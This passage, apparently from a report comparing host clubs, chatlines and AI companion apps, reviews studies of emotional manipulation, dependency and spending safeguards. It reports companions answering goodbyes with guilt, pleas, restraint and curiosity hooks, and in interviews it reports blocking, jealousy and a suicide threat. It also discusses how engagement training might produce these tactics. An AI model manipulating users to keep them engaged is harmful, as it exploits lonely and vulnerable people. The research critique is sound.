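Hosts also appeal to guilt, as Yoshi did when he told a client she was the only person he could ask for help. These appeals can be partly true, since Hikaru would have suffered if Sachiko had stopped coming.

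The promise of marriage is also harder to give up when a customer has already spent a lot of money. Suppose a woman has spent ¥3 million on a host, who says that another ¥500,000 would make him number one. The ¥3 million is gone whether she pays or not, so she should ask only whether his promise is worth ¥500,000. But if she leaves, she has to accept that the earlier money bought her nothing, whereas paying lets her go on thinking of it as an investment. Paying for that reason is the sunk-cost fallacy. Monthly rankings make it harder to resist, because the bottles she bought earlier in the month do bring him closer to the top until the count resets on the first of the next month.

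Companion apps can give users similar reasons to stay. Users who leave lose a character that remembers them and any levels and virtual gifts they have paid for. The character can also plead with them to stay, although it has no income to lose, unlike a paid human companion.

### Goodbyes on six apps

People often tell a chatbot that they are leaving. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) searched three sets of conversations for 60 expressions such as "goodbye" and "gtg". They found at least one of these expressions in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and in about 12% of those with two newer companions. In the longest conversations, the share could exceed half. De Freitas points out in the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) that a goodbye signals to the app that the user is about to go,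 and that a company paid for engagement will be tempted to act on it.

The researchers tested how PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and the wellness app Flourish respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user. After four exchanges it sent a farewell, such as "I think I'll log off now", and the researchers recorded the reply. They did this 200 times on each app. The paper's abstract describes these as 1,200 "real farewells", but they all came from GPT-4o rather than from customers trying to leave.

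Two of the researchers then judged 59% of PolyBuzz's replies to be manipulative, along with 57% of Talkie's, 31% of Replika's, 26.5% of Character.AI's and 13.5% of Chai's. The average for these five apps was 37.4%. Flourish produced no manipulative replies. The table converts the paper's percentages into numbers of replies, which add up to more than 374 because some replies used more than one tactic.

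| Tactic | Example | Replies, out of 1,000 on the five apps |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 128 |
| Plea of hurt | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 79 |
| Pressure to answer | "Why? Are you going somewhere?" | 74 |
| Something to miss | The character offers to show a selfie | 58 |
| Restraint | The character grabs the user's arm | 50 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | The character carries on talking | 12 |

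The definition is broad enough to include "You're leaving already?", which a friend might say at the door without manipulating anyone. If we count only replies that express hurt or try to restrain the user, there are at most 129 in 1,000, or about 13%. Even at that rate, someone who said goodbye once a day would get such a reply about once a week.

### What the replies achieve

In the main experiment, 1,161 adults talked for fifteen minutes to Jessie, a companion built on GPT-4, and then said goodbye. Jessie either wished them a calm and peaceful day or replied with one of five tactics, chosen at random. Participants could then leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short farewell exchange on an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it. The table shows the averages from both experiments.

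| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Something to miss | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Restraint | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Pressure to answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Leaving too soon | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Plea of hurt | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

Every tactic kept people longer than the neutral goodbye. The most effective, "before you go, I want to say one more thing", led to between three and four more messages and 82 more seconds of conversation. The paper's figure for the increase in messages, up to 14 times, is so large because people who got a neutral goodbye sent almost none.

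Part of this gain may have little to do with manipulation, because Jessie's neutral reply closed the conversation while the others invited an answer. A further group in which Jessie asked a harmless question, such as what the person was doing that evening, would have shown how much of the effect comes from inviting any answer at all.

The researchers also asked participants how curious, angry or guilty they had felt and whether they had expected to enjoy continuing, then estimated how much of each tactic's effect these feelings explained. Curiosity explained part of the effect of "one more thing" on time, messages and words. Anger explained some of the extra messages and words after every tactic but not the extra time, which is consistent with participants sending short, angry replies. Guilt and expected enjoyment did not explain the effects.

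Politeness also seems to have mattered, judging by 250 conversations in which people replied to a companion's manipulative farewell. Three quarters of these people repeated that they were leaving, and 43% were polite about it. One person whom Jessie had "grabbed" by the arm offered to talk again after 8 p.m. Another answered a plea with "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol".

A third experiment, with 1,160 people, found that the "one more thing" reply worked as well after a five-minute conversation as after a fifteen-minute one. A host needs weeks of messages and dinners before he can threaten a customer with a break-up, but an app can make a new user curious.

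The ratings of the imaginary app suggest that some tactics would drive customers away. Pleas of hurt and attempts at restraint raised the intention to quit by 24 points or more. But "one more thing", which kept people longest, did not raise it at all. People rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, though apparently not by enough to put them off. Because nobody had used the app, these stated intentions are weaker evidence than the retention figures Chai collected from its own customers.

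The abstract of a talk by De Freitas (2026), also titled *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, adds that curiosity is less likely to make people stay when they perceive an intent to manipulate them. Recognising the manipulation therefore offers some protection. In an interview for *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026), De Freitas says that tactics people fail to notice are particularly pernicious for this reason.

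The extra time is worth very little to a company. The invented user from the earlier comparison of business models spends 30 hours a month on a free app funded by advertising. An extra 82 seconds a day would add about 41 minutes a month and earn the company roughly 7 cents after computing costs. If monthly churn rose from 10% to just over 10.2%, the company would lose more than it gained. So a company that studied its own figures might well remove the pleading from its app but keep the selfies.

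### Breaking up with an AI partner

Participants in these experiments had known Jessie for at most fifteen minutes. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people from seven countries who had begun a romantic relationship with an AI companion between the ages of 18 and 25. Six of the relationships had ended. Thirteen participants shared excerpts from their chats. Some had used companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI, and others had used general assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

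One woman's experience with the app BIMOBIMO comes close to the demand for champagne. When she argued with her AI boyfriend, he would block her, and she had to win him back. The arguments quickly used up her free messages, so she had to pay to keep making up with him.

Other companions appealed to guilt. A man told his ChatGPT partner that he was tired of studying, and it replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it when his life improved. He asked what was worrying it. Another participant said her companion kept asking whether she really loved him and didn't believe her when she swore she did. A woman who had decided to delete Replika after her exams began to doubt the decision while saying goodbye to it.

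When one woman visited her human boyfriend, her Character.AI companion sent her notifications asking why she was with someone else. In another case, a woman tried to end her relationship with a Character.AI companion, and it threatened suicide. Another user had created the character, based on someone in a book who had a mental illness. The threat frightened the woman so much that she is afraid to try an AI relationship again.

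Chen and Hiniker propose the term "relationship-based deceptive patterns" for designs that exploit people's impulse to build and look after relationships, to make them act in the product's interest instead of their own. The term also covers older tricks, such as a button that makes people feel bad about declining an offer. The fee for making up after an argument fits the definition well, because the company earns money when the user tries to repair the relationship. The suicide threat was much crueller but fits less well, because it drove a customer away.

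These accounts show what can happen but not how often. The researchers recruited participants on Reddit, RedNote and Discord. Some had already written publicly about their relationships, and all of them chose which excerpts to share. Chen and Hiniker also conclude that companies design companions to hold on to users, but their evidence is conversations, which don't show what the designers intended.

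Leaving can hurt even when the companion doesn't resist. Tech Times UK's *'I Was Shaking and Crying'* (2026) reports panic and heartbreak among people whose AI relationships had ended. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), a study of online communities, found that users who ended the relationship themselves showed a greater sense of closure. Choosing when to leave may help, or people who choose to leave may already be less attached.

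### The urge to give care

A companion's hurt pleas might affect a user differently after months of conversation. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) proposes an explanation based on attachment theory, which describes how people turn to those they rely on for comfort. Psychologists distinguish this need for comfort from the urge to care for someone who seems distressed. A companion that comforts a user and then begs her to stay appeals to both. If she leaves, she loses a source of comfort and feels that she is abandoning someone who needs her.

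The Tamagotchi, a toy released in 1996, was an earlier machine that needed its owner's care. It had a digital creature that died if neglected. The sociologist Sherry Turkle, whom Karpas quotes, argued that people feel they are in a relationship with such machines even when they know the machine doesn't really understand them. Michal Luria, who studies how people relate to computers, told Karpas that very few users think a chatbot is human, but they respond to it socially anyway.

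Researchers have tested the claim about attachment fairly well. De Freitas cites a study in which Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member. They expected to mourn losing it more than losing any other technology, but less than losing a pet. After Replika removed erotic role-play, its users' Reddit posts became sadder, and the change was larger than among ChatGPT users after a comparable update. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) also describes users grieving after a companion's personality changed.

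The evidence for the caregiving half is thinner. In the audit, apps did simulate distress, and in the experiment with Jessie, a plea of hurt kept people talking a little longer. Neither result shows that people stay because they feel responsible for the companion. The plea was the least effective of the five tactics, and guilt explained none of its effect. De Freitas and colleagues had expected guilt to play little part in such a brief acquaintance, so the experiment was a poor test of longer relationships. One of Chen and Hiniker's interviewees did seem to feel this responsibility. She thought her companion might need company more than she did, because he could feel "alive" only while they were talking.

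De Freitas makes two predictions that could test the caregiving account. If it is right, pleas of distress should become more effective as users grow more attached. Feeling responsible for the companion should help explain why some users spend less time with other people, even after allowing for the comfort the companion gives them. The experiment comparing five-minute and fifteen-minute conversations doesn't settle the first prediction, because it used only the curiosity tactic. A better test would assign people to use a companion for a day or a month, then have it answer their goodbye with either a plea or a plain farewell.

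### Designed, learned or copied

De Freitas and colleagues do not establish how these replies arise. A company might ask for them directly, for example by instructing a character to be sad when the user leaves, without regarding this as manipulation. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) suggests that designers may see human-like cues as normal practice and overlook the ethical problem. The company's written instructions and test records would show whether it had asked for such replies. If it had, characters with very different personalities would probably react to a goodbye in similar ways.

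Training on engagement signals might also teach a model to try to keep users from leaving, since people tend to answer a plea or a question. To test this, researchers would need versions of the same model from before and after that training, so they could send both the same farewells and compare their replies. They could also check whether the reward model scores a pleading goodbye higher than a plain one.

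Or the model might be copying people. Novels and online role-play contain many lovers who beg, sulk and grab each other by the arm, and some of the apps' replies put such actions between asterisks, as people do in role-play. If a model with no engagement training tried to stop users leaving just as often when it played the same character, copying would be enough to explain the behaviour.

Chai has published its methods for training on engagement, yet in the audit it had the lowest rate of manipulative replies among the five apps that gave any. Its retention tests had given it a reason not to train only for longer conversations, but those tests date from 2023, and Chai may have changed its methods since. Advertising doesn't predict the results well either, because Chai carries advertisements and so do PolyBuzz and Talkie, which had the highest rates.

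The choice of character may matter more. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers picked popular characters at random, so a high rate of manipulative replies could partly reflect users' preference for possessive boyfriend characters. Users created many of these characters, including the one that threatened suicide. User preference explains the results less well for Replika, which gives each user a single companion and still produced manipulative replies to 31% of farewells. Researchers could separate the character's influence from the app's by running the same set of characters on every app.

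Flourish shows that a companion app can accept a user's goodbye. De Freitas and colleagues take this as evidence that a company's aims affect how its app behaves. But Flourish offers wellness support rather than romance, which may also explain why its characters don't press users to stay.

The companies have said little. When *Wired* covered the study in 2025, Replika said its companion lets users log off easily and even encourages breaks. That doesn't address the finding, because the researchers were always free to log off and objected to what the character said when they did. Character.AI said it had not reviewed the study and couldn't comment. Whatever the origin of the characters' replies, a company can now repeat the audit on its own app for very little money and train its characters to say goodbye.

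## Who becomes dependent, and what it costs them

Some host-club customers keep spending until they can no longer pay. From 11 December 2023 to 30 March 2024, Tokyo's consumer affairs centre held special consultations for customers in trouble with the clubs and for their families. It handled 87 cases, according to its *Results of the Special Consultation on Harm from Malicious Host Clubs* (2024). The customers were 28.6 years old on average, and their contracts averaged more than 5 million yen, or about $33,000.

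In many of the accounts, the bills were small until the host offered a tab, and then they grew until the customer couldn't pay. One woman in her twenties said her host had threatened to collect the money from her parents' home and had hinted that she should work in the sex trade. A woman in her forties owed 8 million yen and was under pressure to sell her house. One mother said the family had paid off her daughter's tab, but the daughter had left university and was doing sex work.

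Debt and dependency are different problems. A customer whom a club cheated with one enormous bill, for example, may never want to see a host again. The centre sent customers who owed more than they could repay to legal advisers, and those who couldn't stop going to the clubs to services such as the city's mental health centres. Its summary doesn't include the number of people in each group.

People who ask for help are not typical customers. A woman who spends 40,000 yen a month and enjoys it has no reason to call, so the average contract is a poor guide to ordinary spending. The number of cases is also a poor guide to how many women are in trouble, because some will be too ashamed to call or will still hope that the host loves them. Publicity affects the count too. Complaints to the centre about eating out, the category that includes host clubs, rose by 241% in December 2023, and the centre's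 monthly report (2024) attributed the rise to the special consultations. Osaka Prefecture's *On the Problem of Malicious Host Clubs* reports that complaints about host clubs there have stayed at about 20 a year, even after an advice desk opened.

### Heavy spenders and heavy users

Clubs keep their ledgers private, so we can only roughly estimate how much they depend on a few heavy spenders. Sachiko, the widow who supported a host at Fantasy, spent about 23 million yen a year. Industry estimates imply that an average club takes in about 160 million yen a year, so a customer like her would supply about a seventh of its income. Replacing her would take nearly fifty women spending 40,000 yen a month each. She is an extreme case, and her spending predates those estimates by about twenty years, so the calculation shows only that a club could come to depend on a handful of people.

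Gifts to streamers have no upper limit either. But the live-streaming experiment on audience size reported the average gift per viewer, and we can't tell from that average whether a few viewers gave most of the money.

Fewer than 5% of companion-app users subscribe, and a flat fee prevents any subscriber from paying far more than the rest. But how people use chatbots varies enormously. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to check more than 3 million conversations for signs of loneliness, affection or dependence. The study focused on people who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of ChatGPT's voice mode on at least one day.

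Even in this group, most people showed most of these signs in fewer than 1% of their conversations. In the top tenth, the signs appeared regularly, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of conversations. Over time, most heavy users stayed the same or showed fewer signs, while a small minority showed more. Frequent use therefore doesn't steadily deepen everyone's attachment.

### Does heavy use make people lonely?

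Heavy chatbot users tend to be lonelier. Heavy use may make people lonelier, or lonely people may use chatbots more. A randomised trial can separate the two explanations if the researchers randomly assign how much participants use the chatbot.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an MIT Media Lab and OpenAI trial in which 981 adults used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person a format (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and a type of conversation (personal, impersonal or open-ended). At the end of the trial, people who had used the chatbot for longer each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and socialised less than those who had used it less, even after the researchers adjusted for earlier scores. But participants chose how long to talk,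 so something else may explain the link. For example, a breakup during the trial could have made someone both lonelier and more likely to talk to the chatbot.

The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Participants as a whole became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less, so either change might reflect the time of year. Few were close to dependent. After a week, the average score for emotional dependence was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. The heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes a day, whereas Scatter Lab advertises an average of more than two hours for its character-chat app *zeta*.

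In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a language model's internal activity to make five versions of a chatbot, ranging from cold and formal to openly eager for a relationship. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults each talked to one randomly assigned version for five to ten minutes every weekday.

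At first, participants found the warm versions more engaging than the cold ones by 11 points on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet people with a warm version felt sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points on average, and the sadness grew over the month, mainly in the final week, when they were about to lose access. Moderate warmth produced more attachment than maximum warmth, which seems to have put people off. After four weeks, the warm versions had made no measurable difference to loneliness, depression, anxiety or general wellbeing.

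Kirk and colleagues report that 23% of participants showed signals of dependency, meaning that they liked the chatbot less over time but became sadder to leave it. The researchers sorted people into four groups by whether liking and sadness rose or fell, so random changes in both would have put about a quarter of people in each group. The comparison between versions of the chatbot is better evidence. For every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, one more showed this pattern. There was one more for every 11 people when a warm version and personal topics were compared with a cold version and politics. People could meet this definition of dependency without finding the chatbot hard to give up or being harmed by it.

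Other trials compared a chatbot with a different activity. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), some participants talked to Replika while others played word games such as Wordle, and Replika had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a trial in which 296 first-semester students spent two weeks either texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend" or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, by around 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The chatbot did no better than the journal. De Freitas points out that the paired students had met briefly in person beforehand, which may have given texting a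 fellow student an advantage.

A much larger experiment followed more than 12,000 French adults for four weeks. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that talking to a chatbot could make people feel better about the conversation but leave them lonelier.

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) reports a two-week experiment that paid people to stop using AI. It involved 625 American ChatGPT users, and its title gives the main result. The experiment is stronger evidence about cause than a comparison of heavy and light users, but it mostly concerns uses other than companionship. Only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection. People who gave up ChatGPT may have become less lonely because they had to ask a colleague or friend for help instead. Participants also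 had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded anyone badly dependent on it.

The longer-term evidence on companion users is observational. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were more involved with chatbots at the second survey had lower wellbeing, and most of the difference was linked to spending less time with people in person. But involvement at the first survey didn't directly predict wellbeing a year later. The researchers measured current involvement, social contact and wellbeing at the same time, so the pattern would fit equally well if people had lost touch with friends during the year and then turned to a chatbot.

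In the same survey, intensive users were more likely to still be using chatbots a year later, but people who had come mainly for companionship were no more likely to stay than anyone else. Companies may therefore retain users more reliably through daily habit than through affection.

The trials mostly tested short chatbot conversations with people who weren't regular companion users. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, 71.5% of participants had never used a companion chatbot. A more direct test of dependence would be to recruit people who already spend hours a day with a companion, pay a random half to stop for a month, and record how many couldn't.

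### People who say they are addicted

Some users have tried to stop. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* analyses 334 Reddit entries by people describing their own addictive use. The largest group (125 cases) were absorbed in role-play and often preferred its fictional worlds to their own lives. Another 86 were attached to a chatbot as a friend, partner or confidant, and 13 were absorbed in seeking information. People can therefore find an app hard to give up even if they don't regard any character as a partner.

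Among the 197 entries that described symptoms, 55% mentioned being preoccupied with chatbots, 32% described the habit interfering with other parts of life, and 23% described failing to cut down. One person kept deleting the app and downloading it again, and said that doing anything else made their chest hurt. Another spent whole days writing prompts and reading stories, and neglected schoolwork. The women who contacted the Tokyo centre had mainly lost money, whereas these users mainly lost time, sleep or interest in other things, which fits how the two trades charge.

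The researchers found these accounts by searching for words such as "addiction" and "hooked", so the study can't show how common the problem is, but it is evidence against the view that chatbot use causes no one real difficulty. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes a separate study of Replika users over two years. It found that companions gave support, but that signs of distress in users' Reddit posts also increased. People may post more when they are unhappy, and Replika changed over the years, so neither study can establish that the companion caused the distress.

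### What users gain

There is good evidence that AI companions relieve loneliness in the short term. De Freitas reviews experiments, including his own, in which a conversation with an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger, and more than watching YouTube or writing in a journal. This seems to be mainly because people felt heard. Over a week of daily use, people felt relief each day, but it didn't build up.

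That may explain why the students' chatbot did no better than a journal after two weeks. A person can feel less lonely after every conversation but still be just as lonely at the end of the month. Temporary relief is still worth having on a bad evening, as long as it doesn't replace something that would help for longer.

Some benefits may last. In a six-week study of university students, those given a wellness-oriented companion reported better wellbeing and felt more connected to their university than those who weren't. In another study, 3% of Replika users said the app had helped prevent them from taking their own lives. Researchers can't check what would have happened otherwise, but if the app did prevent suicides, that would outweigh a great deal of wasted time.

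In *The AI Amplifier Effect*, Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 people in romantic or other intimate relationships with an AI, most of them young women recruited on a Chinese social network. Ten also had a human partner. Some outcomes were positive, some neutral and some negative. The researchers propose that an AI companion amplifies what is already happening in its user's life, whether that is recovery or withdrawal from other people.

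One woman who had left a violent partner at first modelled her AI on him, then gradually turned the character into a kinder guide. She said she had recently contemplated suicide but now felt confident, and had learned to stay calm when customers complained at work. Another woman got on better with her human partner after talking to her AI about her stress. But eight participants said they had become less interested in seeing friends and family. One now sent photographs of food and scenery to his AI before showing them to anyone else.

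But some people appear on both sides. A young man who had been bullied by classmates described his conversations as healing, and he was also one of the eight who had lost interest in company. A woman in the same position was proud that she no longer needed men or friends, which the researchers count as empowerment. If one person can gain confidence and lose touch with friends through the same relationship, the amplifier idea is too simple. It is also hard to test with these interviews, because the researchers met everyone after the relationship had begun. They interviewed only people whose relationships were continuing, so the study leaves out users who had left because the companion harmed them or they no longer needed it.

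### Adults who know what they are buying

Adults are free to spend money on racehorses and opera, and a defender of commercial intimacy can fairly ask why paying for an attentive companion should be different. Many of the customers Bernstein and Frank studied understood the arrangement and valued it. A host quoted in The Independent's *Japan cracks down on ‘host bar’ culture after accusations of predatory behaviour* says the vast majority of customers have nothing to do with the debt problem. He has an interest in saying so, but the Tokyo figures are consistent with his claim. Treating every lonely customer as incapable of choosing would be insulting and could deprive people of something that helps them.

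This argument depends on the customer knowing what is for sale. About 16% of the people who consulted the Tokyo centre had met the host through a dating app. One woman in her twenties was already seeing a man when he told her he was a host. He took her to his club, and she began to receive large bills for drinks that were supposed to help his sales. She thought she was dating him, so she had never decided to buy a fantasy. Respect for her choices is a reason to give her the refund she asked for.

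The argument also assumes that the customer can stop. The Independent describes a 20-year-old with no family who spent more than 10 million yen on hosts in two years and went into the sex industry to repay her debts. "I wanted to be loved," she said. She may have known exactly what each bottle cost, but her fear that the host would hate her was enough to keep her paying.

Pang and colleagues interviewed a woman who called her AI partner a tool, said he certainly had no real feelings, and compared using him to ordering a host at a bar. Yet she said that she had become selfish and calculating, and that her human partner, friends and therapist had all noticed a change for the worse. After using AI to simulate her dog, she found the real one such a nuisance that she wanted to abandon it. Her therapist, who had first suggested talking to an AI, later advised her to rely on it less, but she couldn't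 accept that. She is the only source for what changed her, but a Reddit user described a similar experience, writing that the hardest part was knowing it wasn't real and being too used to it to stop.

A user can form a habit of talking to a companion even when she knows it is artificial, and her understanding of what it is may change with use. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants who used a warm chatbot for a month saw it as more of a friend and less of a tool than those who used a cold one, by 14 points out of 100. They were also slightly more inclined to believe that AI can be conscious, and keener to seek AI companionship in future. A single conversation had neither of the last two effects.

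Changing people's tastes isn't sinister in itself, since piano lessons do it too. The difference is that the participants wanted more AI companionship even as they found the conversations less engaging. Someone who believes strongly in personal freedom could accept this and still oppose a ban. A customer who fears losing control has good reason to want a limit she can set in advance, while she is calm.

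### Vulnerability and whether the seller can see it

A customer is vulnerable if an offer is more likely to harm her than it would most people. Her vulnerability depends on the trade as well as on her. A host who took only cash would earn little from a student with no savings, but if he offers credit, she can pay with money she hasn't yet borrowed or earned. Japan's education and welfare ministries (2024), in *Warning about Malicious Host Clubs and Where to Get Advice*, asked schools and local authorities to alert young people, because the women harmed included students. A companion app can take up a student's evenings, though it usually can't draw on her future earnings. De Freitas suggests that adolescents may be especially at risk because their sensitivity to other people develops before their impulse control.

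Isolated people are more drawn to a companion, whether human or AI, and have fewer people around to notice when something goes wrong. Bereavement can leave someone both lonely and with more money, as it did Sachiko, who received an insurance payout. De Freitas suggests, though not as a finding, that older app users who have lost relatives or pets may also be especially at risk, because a companion that seems to need care could give them somebody to look after.

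Mental illness can be a cause or a result of dependence. One mother told the Tokyo centre that her daughter had borrowed money to spend on a host, then become depressed while doing sex work. Among the Reddit users absorbed in role-play, 22 described maladaptive daydreaming, or fantasising so much that it interferes with daily life. Some had had the problem for years and said chatbots had made their daydreams more vivid and harder to leave.

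Sellers can often detect these conditions. A host learns about a customer's family, job and worries through ordinary conversation, although he can't diagnose an illness and may misjudge how much money she has. A phone operator can sometimes hear that a caller is a child. Rauh and colleagues found that Replika asks new users directly about their desires and mental health in a long survey. Other apps can look for signs in what users write. Phang and colleagues used a model to do this without anyone reading the conversations, and the signs were more common among people who said in a survey that they considered ChatGPT a friend. The researchers also published the model's instructions, so other companies can copy the method.

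A system that detects dependent users will also flag many people who aren't dependent if dependence is rare. Suppose that 200 of an app's 10,000 users are dependent, and that the system correctly flags 80% of them but also flags 5% of everyone else. It would flag 160 dependent users and 490 others, so about one flagged user in four would be dependent. That is too unreliable to justify locking people out of their accounts, but accurate enough for milder steps, such as stopping a character from asking for gifts, because a user flagged by mistake loses almost nothing.

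## Safeguards in telephone, live-stream and online chat services

Regulators control telephone chatlines mainly through billing rules that apply to every caller. These rules are cruder than scanning conversations for signs of distress, but they don't require anyone to work out which callers are dependent.

A premium-rate call costs more than an ordinary one because the phone company collects money for another business, such as a sex line, and passes on a share. Ofcom's *The future regulation of phone-paid services* (2024) gives several reasons why general consumer law isn't enough for such calls. Callers may not know the price. They may struggle to get a refund, because each sum is small and the bill comes from the phone company rather than the business that earned the money. Callers who can't pay may also lose their phone line.

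### Announcing the price

US safeguards began with price disclosure. Congress passed the Telephone Disclosure and Dispute Resolution Act in 1992, and the Federal Trade Commission's rule under it took effect in November 1993. A call to a 900 number that costs more than $2 must open with a free recorded message that names the company, gives the price and tells callers under 18 to get a parent's permission. The caller then hears a tone and has three seconds to hang up without paying.

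The Act also bars phone companies from cutting off a customer's ordinary service over unpaid 900-number charges and requires them to offer a way to block such numbers.

A price announcement is most useful to someone who is about to make a mistake, such as a caller an operator has sent to a more expensive line without mentioning the cost. It is less useful when calls are charged by the minute, because the recording can give the rate but usually not the total. It does almost nothing for regular callers, such as the lonely academic who talked to Flowers for hours every night, because they presumably know the rate already.

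The American rule also depended on which number the caller dialled. Some adult lines moved to international numbers, where the rule required no announcement and the charge looked like one for an ordinary overseas call.

### British reminders and the forced cut-off

Britain began by restricting who could run a chatline. In November 1989 the telecommunications regulator, Sir Bryan Carsberg, announced that chat services on British Telecom's network would need either a code of practice he accepted or a specific exemption, according to a ministerial answer in the parliamentary record (Hansard, 1989). That December he introduced two codes, one for lines where several strangers talked together and one for one-to-one services. The following summer he announced that he would withdraw recognition of the one-to-one code from 1 August, and one-to-one services would then have to stop until he recognised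 a new code (Hansard, 1990).

Other early controls were milder. In January 1989 the Monopolies and Mergers Commission, which investigated markets for the government, recommended that customers be able to bar premium-rate calls from their line. British Telecom had introduced this by February 1991, when an MP asked about providing the services only to subscribers who requested them in writing (Hansard, 1991). A dependent caller had to act against his own habit to bar the calls, whereas under the MP's proposal he would have had no access to them until he asked for it.

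The Commission also proposed a compensation scheme for chatlines. By July 1991 the scheme also covered other live services, but not recorded ones, as a minister confirmed in Hansard (1991).

For most of the next three decades, a specialist body funded by the industry wrote and enforced the detailed rules. It was called PhonepayPlus for a time and later the Phone-paid Services Authority, and Ofcom approved its codes. From the late 1990s, its strongest rule required companies to end a live call, such as one to a sex line, once it had cost the caller about £30.

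In 2015 the regulator raised this limit from £30.65 (its level after a tax rise) to £45. It added a spending reminder at £15 and required callers to agree before a call could continue past about £30. Ofcom's *Approval of the PhonepayPlus Code of Practice (thirteenth Edition)* gives inflation and higher permitted prices among the reasons for the increase. The maximum price was rising from £1.28 a minute to £3, before tax, so callers to the most expensive lines would reach the new limit after twelve and a half minutes, compared with 20 minutes under the old limit and price. The new limit excluded the separate charge that the caller's own phone company adds.

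The company Mobjizz argued that adults should answer for what they choose to buy and that sex lines should have no cap. Ofcom replied that such services were compulsive and that callers found it hard to keep track of the cost. AIME, a trade association, wanted reminders based on time instead of money, and unobtrusive enough not to spoil the call. The regulator kept them tied to money because callers most needed to know the cost. AIME had a point about enjoyment, but a reminder is useless if nobody notices it, and the bell in a taxi-dance hall worked because it stopped the dance.

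The regulator had also commissioned research in which 91% of consumers welcomed caps. This is good evidence that caps are popular, but it doesn't show whether they reduced anyone's spending.

Under the 2021 code, the limit was £40 and companies still had to end the call. Ofcom then took over day-to-day regulation and replaced the code with *The Regulation of Premium Rate Services Order 2024* (2024), which came into force on 1 February 2025. The consultation draft, also titled *The Regulation of Premium Rate Services Order 2024* (2024), required companies running chatlines, sex lines or other live entertainment lines to tell callers when a call had cost £15. At £30 they needed the caller's express consent to go on charging, and at £40 they had to stop charging unless the caller rang again. Ofcom kept these rules with minor changes to the text and made clear that companies must give the notices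 during the call.

But the final Order has no forced cut-off. When BT asked about the change, Ofcom answered that the harm lay in charging more than £40, so companies should be free to continue calls at no charge. It expected most companies to hang up. This is reasonable if only money is at stake, but the old rule also ended the call for people who couldn't bring themselves to say goodbye, without their having to ask.

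Both the old rule and the new one let a caller start again from zero by redialling. This is a weakness, especially since Flowers's colleagues were good at persuading callers to ring back. But the caller does at least have to decide whether to redial, and he does so when the operator is no longer talking to him.

### Ten pounds at a time

For text chat, a company must notify the customer when charges first reach £10, and again each time they rise by at least another £10. It must send the notice free and separately from any promotion, with instructions for stopping. If a message cost £1.50, a notice would arrive after every seventh one. The company Action 4 doubted that sending free notices during a chat was practical. Ofcom pointed out that customers exchange separate messages, which leaves time to send a notice between them.

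The draft required each notice to give the amount spent since the customer began or since the previous notice, whichever was more recent. Someone who had spent £200 could therefore have received twenty texts, each reporting about £10, and would have to add them up herself. Ofcom listed only small changes to this article in the final version. A cumulative total for the month would be more informative and cost no more to send.

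The definition of text chat is also narrow, covering only services that connect at least two consumers when neither knows beforehand who the other will be. A customer who exchanges texts with a paid operator using an invented profile, as at Texting Factory, seems to fall outside the £10 rule because the conversation involves only one consumer.

### A limit for the month

Payments law sets a separate limit. Firms that handle payments for customers normally need authorisation, but phone companies can add charges for voice services and digital content to the bill without it if no single payment exceeds £40 and no subscriber's payments exceed £240 in a month. The FCA, Britain's financial regulator, says in its guidance that companies using this exemption must notify it and supply an auditor's opinion each year that they have kept within the limits.

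EE's *About Premium Rate Services and the Payment Services Directive 2* describes how one mobile network applies the rule. EE texts customers when they reach 80% of either limit, and those on a call in the UK also hear a warning. At £40 the network disconnects the call, but the customer can redial. At £240 the customer cannot spend any more until the next billing period. The monthly limit covers all premium-rate services together, and EE will not raise it on request.

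The table shows how much talk these limits allow at two prices. It leaves out the phone company's own charge for the call.

| Price per minute, including tax | Notice at £15 | Consent at £30 | £40 limit for one call | £240 limit for the month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £3.60 (the maximum set in 2015) | 4 minutes | 8 minutes | 11 minutes | 1 hour 7 minutes |
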